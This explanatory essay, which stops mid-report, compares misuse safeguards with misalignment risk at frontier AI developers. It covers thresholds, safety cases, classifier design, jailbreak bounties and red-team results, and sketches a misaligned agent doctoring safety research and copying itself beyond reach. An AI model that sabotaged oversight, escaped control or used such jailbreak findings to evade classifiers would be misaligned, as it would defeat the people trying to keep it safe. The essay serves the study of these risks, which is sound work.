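# Why misuse safeguards let developers release more capable AI models but do not limit a misaligned model

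## What are the two dangers, and what is a capability ceiling?

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build the most capable AI models and have to decide whether each new one is safe enough to release. For several years, their usual reason for judging a model safe was that it was too weak to cause a catastrophe, whoever used it. In 2025 that reason began to fail. Several companies released models with heightened safeguards that year because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the press release for an international review of AI risks. Those safeguards keep the models from helping people who want to do harm. A second danger is that a model itself does serious damage that nobody asked for, and it is much less clear what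 safeguards aimed at users can do about that.

### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

The two dangers can be told apart by who the adversary is. In misuse it is the user, and in misalignment it is the AI, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for handling very capable AI.

Misuse means that a person uses a model to cause severe harm. For example, someone with a little laboratory training might ask a chatbot how to obtain and grow a dangerous pathogen, and the model could explain each step and correct the person's errors. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes this kind of case in one of the company's four priority risks, which is that individuals or small groups with limited resources gain access to chemical or biological weapons through a model. The concern is uplift, which is how much the model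 raises a person's chance of causing the harm compared with doing without it. An expert may gain little from an answer that would get a beginner past the hardest step, so much of the worry concerns beginners. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, define a novice as someone with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000 available.

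A misaligned model pursues aims or takes actions its developer did not intend and would not accept. In the typical case, an AI company assigns its safety research to an agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, running code and using other software. The agent alters the results so that a dangerous successor looks harmless, and no malicious customer is involved. Anthropic calls this sabotage, and considers cases where a model pursues a dangerous goal persistently, pursues one only in certain situations, or simply makes a mistake when the stakes are high. Shah and colleagues do not count honest mistakes as misalignment, which, as they use the term, requires the system to know that it is acting against the developer's intent. They use "know" broadly, to include a bias that the model learned in training and follows as if by instinct.

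The worst outcome of misalignment is loss of control, in which a misaligned model causes severe harm by its own actions and people cannot stop or correct it in time. Suppose the company in the example trusts the doctored results and gives the successor wide access to its computers. The successor copies itself to machines the company cannot reach and keeps doing damage from there after the company switches off the original. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the review behind the press release, lists three conditions for such a scenario: the system must have the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. A model deployed as a customer-service chatbot has fewer opportunities than the same model deployed as an agent with access to cloud servers. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of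 control is. Some find human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the dangerous behavior first.

The two dangers can also overlap. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned model that recruits a criminal to help smuggle it out of the company. A person might also instruct a model to escape human control. Such cases are harder to classify, but a model that does harm because a user wants it to is still different from one that does harm unasked.

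### Weights, internal deployment and external release

The criminal would smuggle out a file containing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has billions of them, and they determine what it can do. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's account checks and filters, and can retrain it to stop refusing requests. Some developers publish their weights. The companies named above keep their leading models' weights on servers they control and let customers send requests through a website or a programming interface, so they can put protections between the customer and the model.

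Much of a product's behavior can depend on things other than the model's weights, as two models from June 2026 show. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test report released with the models, explains that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights. Fable 5 is open to everyone and has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 goes only to a small number of trusted partners, with the relevant safeguards lifted. When Fable 5's safeguards detect hacking work, an older and weaker model answers instead, so the public gets roughly the older model's hacking ability even though the stronger ability is still in Fable 5's weights.

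External release means giving some or all people outside the company access to a model. Internal deployment means using a model inside the company that made it, whether or not the public can use it too. Internal deployment normally comes first. For example, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 for its own research, model training and security before releasing it. Sometimes no release follows. In August, Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that Anthropic was keeping back an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos.

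The decision to release a model matters most for misuse by outsiders, because the novice with the pathogen needs access to it. The agent that falsifies safety research can do harm without being released, since it is already in use inside the company. An unreleased OpenAI model reached external systems during internal cybersecurity testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), and OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of that type while it strengthened its safeguards. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI committed to stronger monitoring and containment at every stage of training. METR, an outside organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined the misalignment risk from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier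 Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

### Capability thresholds

METR also supplied the idea behind most developers' safety policies. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published under its earlier name, ARC Evals, METR asked each developer to state what level of capability it could handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would stop. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger protections. Anthropic adopted the first such policy in September 2023.

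This approach was attractive because a company could commit itself before anyone knew when the dangers would arrive. Looking back as it published the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) describes the principle as "if-then", meaning that if a model exceeds a certain level, stricter safeguards must be in place. METR hoped that people who feared AI and people who thought the fear premature could both accept this, since development would halt if dangerous abilities appeared and continue if they did not. Anthropic also wanted a rule that would force its own staff to build safeguards in time, and it wanted competitors to adopt similar rules. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety policies. By the end of 2025, twelve policies were public, nine of them with capability thresholds,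 according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A California law, Senate Bill 53, now requires large developers to publish how they define and assess such thresholds.

METR's original proposal already called for different protections against the two dangers. For a model that could help with biological weapons, METR wanted restrictions that would stop users, including employees, from getting that help, and security strong enough to prevent theft of the weights. For a model that could acquire resources and copy itself across the internet, it wanted security against thieves and possibly against the model itself, and in the longer run assurance that the model was aligned. In practice, the misuse protections came into force first. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, noted that Anthropic's policy had until then taken effect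 mainly against high-stakes misuse by humans.

Some policies set capability thresholds for release, and others set them for development. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) does both. A model with "High" capability must have sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability must also have them during development.

### Two ways to argue that a model is safe

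A threshold marks when a developer needs more protection, but the developer still has to show that the protection is enough. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases for this. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. For AI models, two kinds of argument matter most here.

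The inability argument is that a model is safe because it could not cause the harm even if it, or its user, tried. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer would make this argument. A red team, a group of people whose job is to attack the system, lists ways that users or the model itself could cause a catastrophe. The team then designs proxy tasks, which are safer stand-ins for the difficult steps in those plans. The developer trains the model to do the proxy tasks, so that a failure reflects a lack of ability rather than a badly worded request. If the model still fails, the developer concludes that it could not carry out the real plans either. That conclusion could be wrong if the red team missed a way to cause a catastrophe, or if other people later build software around the model that extends what it can do.

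An inability argument can cover both dangers, provided the developer tests the abilities relevant to each. A model too weak to break into a power company's network cannot do it for a criminal or on its own initiative, so the argument does not depend on knowing the model's goals.

That convenience disappears as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer use those tests to argue strongly that the risk was low. The tests did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are already available by the time such a study ends.

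The alternative is the safeguard argument: the case that a model able to help cause the harm is safe because protections stop that from happening. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues start their worked example where tests have already found meaningful uplift, which rules out an inability argument. Their developer tries to show instead that, with safeguards in place, the expected harm stays below a chosen level. For misuse, the protections are of four kinds, here called misuse safeguards:

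- Refusal training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests.
- A misuse classifier is a separate detector that reads requests, answers or the model's internal activity and blocks dangerous content.
- Access restrictions limit who can use the model, or which of its abilities they can use.
- Customer vetting checks who those people are and what they need the model for.

The main threat to these measures is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help it is meant to refuse. A universal jailbreak works on most such requests, so someone who finds one can get nearly all the help the safeguards were blocking.

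A safeguard argument is narrower than an inability argument. The version outlined by Clymer and colleagues assumes that the model poses no risk of the relevant kind except by helping novices along a particular path. It also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it will in use, and is not faking good behavior for the evaluators. Both assumptions are reasonable in a case about misuse, but together they set aside much of what makes a misaligned model dangerous. A developer that can no longer argue that a misaligned model would be unable to cause a catastrophe needs another argument. Clymer and colleagues describe two it could use: that control measures would stop the model even if it tried its best to cause a catastrophe, or that the model is trustworthy and would not try.

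### The two ceilings

A capability ceiling is the highest capability at which a developer can argue convincingly that a risk is acceptable. Each danger has its own ceiling. The misuse ceiling applies to the risk from people misusing the model, given the developer's safeguards, and the loss-of-control ceiling applies to the risk from the model's own actions. A threshold is the capability at which a developer must add protection before going ahead with the model, whereas a ceiling is the capability above which the protection it has is not enough.

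The claim is that misuse safeguards raise the misuse ceiling but leave the loss-of-control ceiling roughly where it was. If this is right, better classifiers and stricter vetting would let a developer release a more capable model at the same risk from its users, but they would do little to limit what that model could do if it were misaligned.

Both ceilings depend on how much risk the developer, or a regulator, is prepared to accept, and proposals differ widely. As an illustration, Buhl and colleagues call a risk unacceptable once the yearly chance of an event with 1,000 or more deaths reaches one in ten million. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues mention 0.1 percent as a possible limit on the probability of a catastrophe over the deployment period. A model with the same test results could therefore meet one standard but not the other.

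The judgment can also change within months. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) recounts that Anthropic at first considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a general release of a Mythos-class model, but released one, Fable 5, to the public less than three months later. Anthropic had built safeguards it trusted in the meantime; the model had not become weaker. But Axios also reported that in August the company raised its estimate of the other danger, the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations, from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

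## How can a developer release a model that has crossed a misuse threshold?

The developer can add safeguards to the model and argue that they bring the risk back down to an acceptable level. Clymer and colleagues consider the risk acceptable if the dangerous model with its safeguards is about as risky as a weaker model without any. Judging such a claim requires knowing what the safeguards do to a request and how hard they make it for a determined person to get an answer.

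### The path of a dangerous request

Suppose a novice who wants to grow a dangerous pathogen opens an account with an AI company. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the company asks for proof of identity through a service such as login.gov, the US government's sign-in system. The company learns little about the novice's intentions from this check, but a novice who loses the account will struggle to open another without arousing suspicion.

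Vetting becomes stricter for customers who want fewer restrictions. A vaccine researcher may need answers about pathogens that the public version of a model withholds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes how a developer can give such researchers a less restricted version after checking their identity and purpose. Anthropic's criteria, in a plan from October 2024, were how trustworthy the customer is overall and how beneficial the intended use is. Vetted customers also become targets, because a criminal who takes over a researcher's account gets the researcher's access. The Forum therefore suggests that developers require good security from these customers and watch for signs of a takeover, such as logins from unexpected places.

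The novice has only an ordinary account, and asks how to grow the pathogen. An input classifier checks the request before the model receives it. The simplest classifier is a language model instructed to decide whether a text is harmful. It is easy to set up, but slow and expensive to run on every request. A classifier trained for the purpose costs less to run, and a probe costs even less. A probe is a small program that reads the numbers the main model computes as it processes a text. It can sometimes catch a request that looks harmless on the surface, though developers generally have to retrain it for each new model. For hacking requests to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic uses a probe to screen all traffic and sends anything suspicious to a separate language model. The decision to block the conversation depends on both results.

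No classifier separates harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly, so Anthropic also blocks some requests that are probably harmless, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company calls this a safety margin. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifier gets answers only to requests in this margin, and those answers are of little use for an attack. The margin also blocks some requests from legitimate users, and Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

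If the classifier lets the request through, the model itself may refuse it. Developers train the model to refuse by showing it examples of refusals and then rewarding the answers that human or AI raters prefer. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that this training changes the model's surface behavior but not its underlying capabilities. A novice may still get an answer by rephrasing the question or breaking it into innocent-looking steps.

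An output classifier then reads the answer together with the request. In Anthropic's 2024 plan, the classifier updates its score with each token (a word or piece of a word), so it can stop an answer partway through.

Slower checks run later and look for misuse across many exchanges. A novice can spread a project over many small requests, or over several accounts, so that no single exchange looks alarming. Finding these patterns requires records, and Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. In 2024 it planned to have a small, cheap model scan the records and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. People can also review the flagged cases. They judge ambiguous ones better than software does, but they are slow, and some customers do not want strangers reading their work.

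When the checks find that an account keeps making suspicious requests, the company in Clymer and colleagues' example first suspends the account, then warns the user, then closes the account. In the worst cases, an employee reviews the record and reports the user to the authorities. The company also collects jailbreaks, adds them to the training data of the model and its classifiers, and updates both every 24 hours. It pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys them on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might spend. A jailbreak may therefore stop working within a day, and the novice, who needs weeks of help, has to keep finding new ones.

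### Why stolen weights defeat every safeguard

Account checks, classifiers and logs run on the developer's computers, so they don't cover a stolen copy of the weights. Refusal training is part of the weights, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that fine-tuning on a few dozen harmful examples is sometimes enough to undo it. The developer also cannot cut off the thief's access or patch the stolen copy.

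A developer that argues for releasing a dangerous model therefore needs evidence about its security as well as its classifiers. Anthropic's 2024 plan included making access to the weights temporary and subject to approval by more than one person, and using fake weights as bait for intruders. Such measures may stop criminals but fail against a foreign intelligence service, so a developer that claims its weights are safe should specify which attackers they are safe from.

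### Turning safeguards into an estimate of risk

The argument depends on three estimates: how often people would succeed without the model, how often they would succeed with an unprotected model, and how hard it is to get past the safeguards. An example with invented numbers shows how these combine.

Suppose 200 determined novices try to make a biological weapon each year. Without the model, 0.1 percent of them succeed, which gives 0.2 expected successes a year. With free use of the model, 2 percent succeed, which gives 4 a year. The developer then adds safeguards, and 1 novice in 50 gets past them. Those 4 people have the model's full help and account for 0.08 expected successes. The other 196 don't have its help and account for 0.196. The total is about 0.28 a year.

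| Situation | Expected successes per year | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.2 | 0 |
| Model without safeguards | 4 | 3.8 |
| Model with safeguards | about 0.28 | about 0.08 |

The last column is the uplift for the whole group, which is the number of novices, times the share who get past the safeguards, times the difference the model makes to each one's chance of success. A developer willing to accept at most 0.1 additional successes a year could release this model with its safeguards but not without them.

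Suppose the next model raises a novice's chance of success to 10 percent. With the same safeguards, it would add about 0.4 successes a year, four times the limit. To release it, the developer would have to raise the misuse ceiling by improving the safeguards, cutting the share who get through from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 200.

Clymer and colleagues use the same logic, but measure safeguards by the time they cost. Novices differ in how long they will keep trying, and the longer they try, the better their chances. The yearly risk in any situation is

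R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts, D is the expected damage from a success, f(t) describes how much time novices are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. Experts estimate p(t) for a world without the model, and use tests of dangerous capabilities to estimate it for the unprotected model. For the protected model, the developer shifts the unprotected curve to the right:

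p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Here r is the number of dangerous requests the novice has had answered, Q is the number the novice would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the extra time needed to get r requests past the safeguards. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a novice needs 60 answers and makes two requests a day. Without safeguards, the work takes 30 days. If evading the safeguards adds 45 days, the novice needs 75 days for the same chance of success, and anyone who gives up after two months stops before getting all 60 answers. The uplift is the risk with the protected model minus the risk with no model.

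To measure E(r), experts first write a set of requests that a novice following this path would need to make. A red team then tries to get the model to answer them, and the developer grades each answer from 0, for useless, to 1, for as helpful as the unprotected model's. This produces a curve for each team member, showing how many requests they got answered in a given time. Account bans would constantly interrupt this work, so the developer measures their effect separately. It tells the testers when they would have lost an account and adds time to their scores. A second team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks. The testers should be more skilled than a typical novice and well paid for success, so that any error is likely to overstate the risk.

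A good test result before release may not last, because many more people look for jailbreaks once the model is released. The developer in the example keeps its red team working and promises to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the forecast risk approaches the limit. Clymer and colleagues tested this promise with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeated all the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the limit because novices needed time to use the model's help, so responding within a month was fast enough.

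That margin depends on the kind of harm. If an attacker needs only a few answers or a few days, the developer has no time to react, and Clymer and colleagues leave this problem open. Their method also works less well when there are many routes to the same harm, because a set of test requests can easily miss one. Some cyberattacks seem to pose both problems. Even for a slow project such as growing a pathogen, Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain inputs. Some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can choose ones that exaggerate the danger. Such a model is mainly useful for showing which estimates the decision depends on, and it can't support a precise probability.

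The developer can also change other terms in the equation. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the example it helped write, mentions hardening critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. This lowers an attack's chance of success or the damage it does, even if the attacker gets past the safeguards.

The argument that safeguards prevent misuse depends on the model behaving after release as it did in testing. Part of the evidence for this is that the model cannot cause large-scale harm autonomously. The argument about misuse therefore relies partly on the model being unable to do such harm even if it were misaligned.

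### The change of argument in 2025

Developers had planned for safeguard arguments before they needed them. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues described one for misuse, alongside the inability argument.

Anthropic made the change in May, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include a deployment standard to prevent misuse by customers and a security standard to prevent theft of the weights. OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT Agent, the first model it treated as having "High" capability in biology, and in August with GPT-5. Google DeepMind and xAI took similar positions in August on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Grok 4. All four companies said only that their models might have dangerous biological capabilities.

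This chronology comes from AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an essay by Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices. Stein-Perlman thinks the old argument failed earlier than the companies admitted. Leading models already outperformed almost all expert virologists on questions in the experts' own specialties, and the companies had not shown that the previous generation lacked dangerous abilities.

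Stein-Perlman also criticizes the new argument, more for some companies than for others. Anthropic, and to a lesser extent OpenAI, had published a reasonable plan and decent evidence that their classifiers were hard to evade, though not a complete safety case. Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about its safeguards. xAI said that Grok 4 refused almost all harmful requests, yet the model answered direct questions about making the nerve agent sarin. Stein-Perlman allows that xAI may have deliberately chosen narrow safeguards that didn't cover such questions.

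Stein-Perlman found the security claims either missing or doubtful. Anthropic said it was well protected against organized criminals, but in May 2025, shortly before its new standard took effect, it had changed the wording to exclude all sophisticated insiders, rather than only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision, while Stein-Perlman guesses that the company made it because it could not meet the earlier version. A stronger objection is that an outsider who hacks an employee's account can do what the employee can do, so weak protection against insiders is also weak protection against many outsiders.

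Stein-Perlman nevertheless considers misuse by customers the easier problem. A developer only has to avoid adding much to the help people can get from other models, and if misuse became serious, companies would notice and could stop offering their models widely. AI Lab Watch considers misalignment and theft by states much harder problems, and judged the companies far less prepared for either. If so, a company's success with classifiers would be weak evidence of how well it will handle the harder problems.

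### Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The clearest example of a release that depends on safeguards began a year later, in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but decided not to release it generally. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself, an ability useful both to defenders repairing software and to criminals breaking into it. Anthropic gave the model only to organizations that maintain important software, in a program called Project Glasswing, under terms that limited its use to cybersecurity. The company had never before published a system card for a model without selling the model generally.

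Anthropic restricted the model because of its cybersecurity capabilities and said that wider access would depend on better safeguards. Its safety policy did not require the restriction. The company had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from the model was low in every category the policy covered, and that the risk from new biological weapons would stay low even after a general release.

Anthropic later said that in the month before its next launch, it moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on those safeguards. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the timing had much to do with greater confidence in the safeguards.

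The two models share the same weights, so they differ in how requests are handled. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers hacking requests sent to Fable 5, along with most requests about biology and chemistry, and the user sees a notice each time. Outside developers using Fable 5 through its API get a refusal with a reason by default, but they can choose to have Opus 4.8 answer instead. Classifiers also screen for attempts to train a rival model on Fable 5's answers and for work on building frontier AI models. Anthropic reported at launch that fewer than 5 percent of sessions triggered any of these safeguards.

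Tests of the two models behind Fable 5 show how much the classifiers withhold. Anthropic asked each model to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4 percent of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8 percent.

The substitution makes the safeguard argument simpler. Anthropic can argue that hackers gain nothing over Opus 4.8, which is already public, without estimating the total damage they might do with Fable 5. The company said in a statement, reproduced in IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026), that the safeguards make Fable's risks comparable to those of models already deployed across the industry. Clymer and colleagues proposed this kind of comparison with a weaker model. A model released on this basis can still carry whatever risk the weaker models carry, and the argument fails if someone finds a reliable way past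 the classifiers. Outside testers had made some progress by launch but had found no universal jailbreak.

In cybersecurity, Anthropic again did more than its thresholds demanded, since Mythos 5 fell in the lower of its two risk tiers. In biology and chemistry, the thresholds did matter. The company uses two:

- CB-1 covers known weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education to make or obtain, and then use, a chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe.
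- CB-2 covers new weapons. A model reaches it if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, as it had with earlier models. It was not fully confident that the model had reached that threshold, but the model gave specific, usable information that would save even experts a good deal of time. The model scored 0.56 on a virology test that includes images, while experts averaged 0.221. Anthropic used classifiers, controlled who was exempt from them, rewarded people who reported jailbreaks, and secured the model's weights. With these safeguards, it considered the remaining risk low but not negligible.

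CB-2 was a closer call. In one exercise, six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an expert in language models to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. They had 16 hours. Two of the three teams without a specialist did better than all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI. If generalists with the model can outperform specialists, the model may be replacing rare expertise, which is what CB-2 describes.

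Other results showed the model's limits. When five teams used it to plan a biological attack, every plan had critical gaps. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it sometimes carried out plans after detecting flaws in them. Nobody tested its designs in a laboratory, so it is unknown whether they would work. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, using a definition it had revised two weeks earlier, but one exercise with six teams is too little evidence to establish whether the model met that threshold.

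Anthropic did not rely on that judgment alone for the release. It believed the unprotected model could significantly help a well-funded group, so it gave Fable 5 broader biology classifiers than a model below CB-2 needed. It planned to offer selected researchers a version without these classifiers but with the hacking safeguards. It conceded that a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt would have a significant chance of getting the unprotected biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights, but it did not think states were prioritizing such attempts. It rated the overall risk from new weapons as low, but higher than for any earlier model and very uncertain.

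Three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model after learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The company then trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

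Anthropic could assess Mythos 5 and Fable 5 separately for misuse, because the classifiers determine which abilities a customer can reach. It tested Mythos 5 for misalignment and expected Fable 5 to be similar, since they are the same underlying model. The public release added two ways a misaligned model might do harm, by undermining research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments. Anthropic still rated the overall risk from misalignment as very low.

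## How far do safeguards raise the misuse ceiling, and what lowers it again?

How far they raise it depends mainly on the share of attackers who get past them. In the invented example above, 200 novices a year tried to make a biological weapon. Without a model, 0.1 percent of them succeeded, and the developer accepted at most 0.1 additional successes a year. If a share s of the novices gets the model's full help, the model can raise each one's chance of success to at most

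p_max = 0.001 + 0.1 / (200 × s)

| Share of novices who get past the safeguards | Highest acceptable chance of success with the model |
|---|---|
| All of them | 0.15 percent |
| 1 in 50 | 2.6 percent |
| 1 in 200 | 10.1 percent |

Safeguards that stop 49 novices out of 50 let a developer release a far more capable model. If s rises again, the ceiling falls, even though the model has not changed. Developers cannot observe s directly, so they pay people to attack the safeguards, then estimate s from the time and skill the attacks take.

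### Attacks on Fable 5's safeguards

Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers follow the design of Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic published in 2025. A written set of rules, the constitution, describes what to allow and block, and the classifier learns from examples that fit those rules. For Fable 5, Anthropic weighted the examples toward long tasks that a model carries out by itself, because these make large-scale abuse possible.

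To test the classifiers, Anthropic wrote realistic attack tasks, such as exploiting a software flaw or building ransomware. Its older models Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete them. So if an attacker could not get Fable 5 to complete one, the safeguards were probably the reason, not a lack of ability.

The largest test was a bug bounty, run with the security company Gray Swan, that paid people for jailbreaks. By June 5, the public part had received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equates to roughly 1,000 hours of work. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Two people each found a method that worked on one task, and both tasks were among the simpler ones, with defensive as well as criminal uses. The public participants attacked Opus 4.8, which had nearly the same safeguards as Fable 5. A private competition on Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions and produced no jailbreak.

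A thousand hours is not much for an organization, since ten people working full time would reach it in under three weeks. The participants also had no programmatic access to the model, so they could not automate their attacks on a large scale, and they could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. The bounty is good evidence that a lone criminal with a few evenings to spend will fail, but weak evidence about a group with months and a budget.

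Anthropic's internal red-teaming came closer to simulating a patient attacker. The company built an automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 without safeguards, gave it up to 400 turns per run and let it start again after a block. It got Opus 4.7 to complete 73 percent of a set of short tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57 percent, each with its normal safeguards. Fable 5 completed 5 percent. Anthropic does not regard that 5 percent as a serious weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses. The attacker was limited to methods that Opus 4.7 could devise, and a well-funded team could combine better models with human experts.

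The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did use human experts, along with automated methods, against the final launch version. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several malicious steps, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long attack. They were still working on this when Anthropic released the model. Another outside tester, Trajectory Labs, spent five days adapting an earlier attack to the launch safeguards, and then got the safeguarded Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in Firefox. It spent about five more days looking for a universal jailbreak and did not find one.

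These results roughly match Anthropic's earlier statement that it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. A well-funded attacker can spend far longer. It also has to avoid account bans and later reviews of its traffic, and it may lose a working jailbreak when Anthropic updates the classifiers. The tests concentrated on the classifiers, so they show little about how much these other obstacles would slow a careful group that kept its discoveries secret. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) concludes from Anthropic's August report that AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other channels, and he doubts that AISI is near the limit of what an attacker could do.

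Safeguards have nevertheless improved. The AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on tests of more than 30 AI systems. Every system had some weakness, but the time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. AISI took about six hours to find one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Digital Today reported. That jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, including requests for long tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI had not found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 after more than two days, but it warned against comparing the times because it had a compressed schedule and had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test.

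### Which jailbreaks matter

A jailbreak lowers the ceiling only if it gives attackers something they could not get elsewhere. The jailbreak that led to the government's June order against Fable 5 came from Amazon researchers, who used it to make the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, demonstrate an attack. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. A new classifier blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also interrupts routine coding more often.

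In July Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks, from 0 to 4, with each level several times as serious as the one below. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to obtain. One of Anthropic's examples is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. This jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw then, but it would score 0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

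By September, Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1. "Critical" is the top level of the scale, so this result doesn't rule out less severe jailbreaks.

Developers also relax safeguards deliberately, because blocking too much makes a model less useful. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that narrowing the model's block on biology questions in August cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 percent. The company checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests and research questions that could serve either harmful or legitimate purposes. If the classifier accurately separates these from harmless questions, the misuse ceiling stays where it was, but the narrower block leaves less room for mistakes.

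### What GPT-6 Astra's refusals measure

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a large improvement in the model's own refusals, the layer of protection beneath the classifiers. In OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The gap between the two models partly reflects how OpenAI builds such tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that AI attackers wrote the prompts specifically to get past GPT models, and that OpenAI expected earlier GPT models to do badly. Astra could also have done well just by learning to recognize the attackers used in its training. To check for this, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of the training data.

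Attackers can try more than once, so a model that refuses 91.5 percent of a fixed set of prompts may stop fewer than 91.5 percent of attackers. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, someone who made 20 attempts would have about an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses one version of a request will often refuse similar versions. OpenAI therefore also used automated attackers that adapt to the model's answers, and counted the model as successful only if it withstood every attempt. Astra also improved on earlier models in this test.

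OpenAI ran these jailbreak tests without the classifiers and other safeguards it uses in its products, so the results understate how hard the whole system is to beat. They also cannot show how long the classifiers would delay an attacker who had already gotten past the refusals.

### Eleven months without classifiers

All this testing was done with the safeguards switched on. In its Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not been running on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when the company first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access during that time and produced about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon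 filters off* (2026), which quotes the Risk Report at length.

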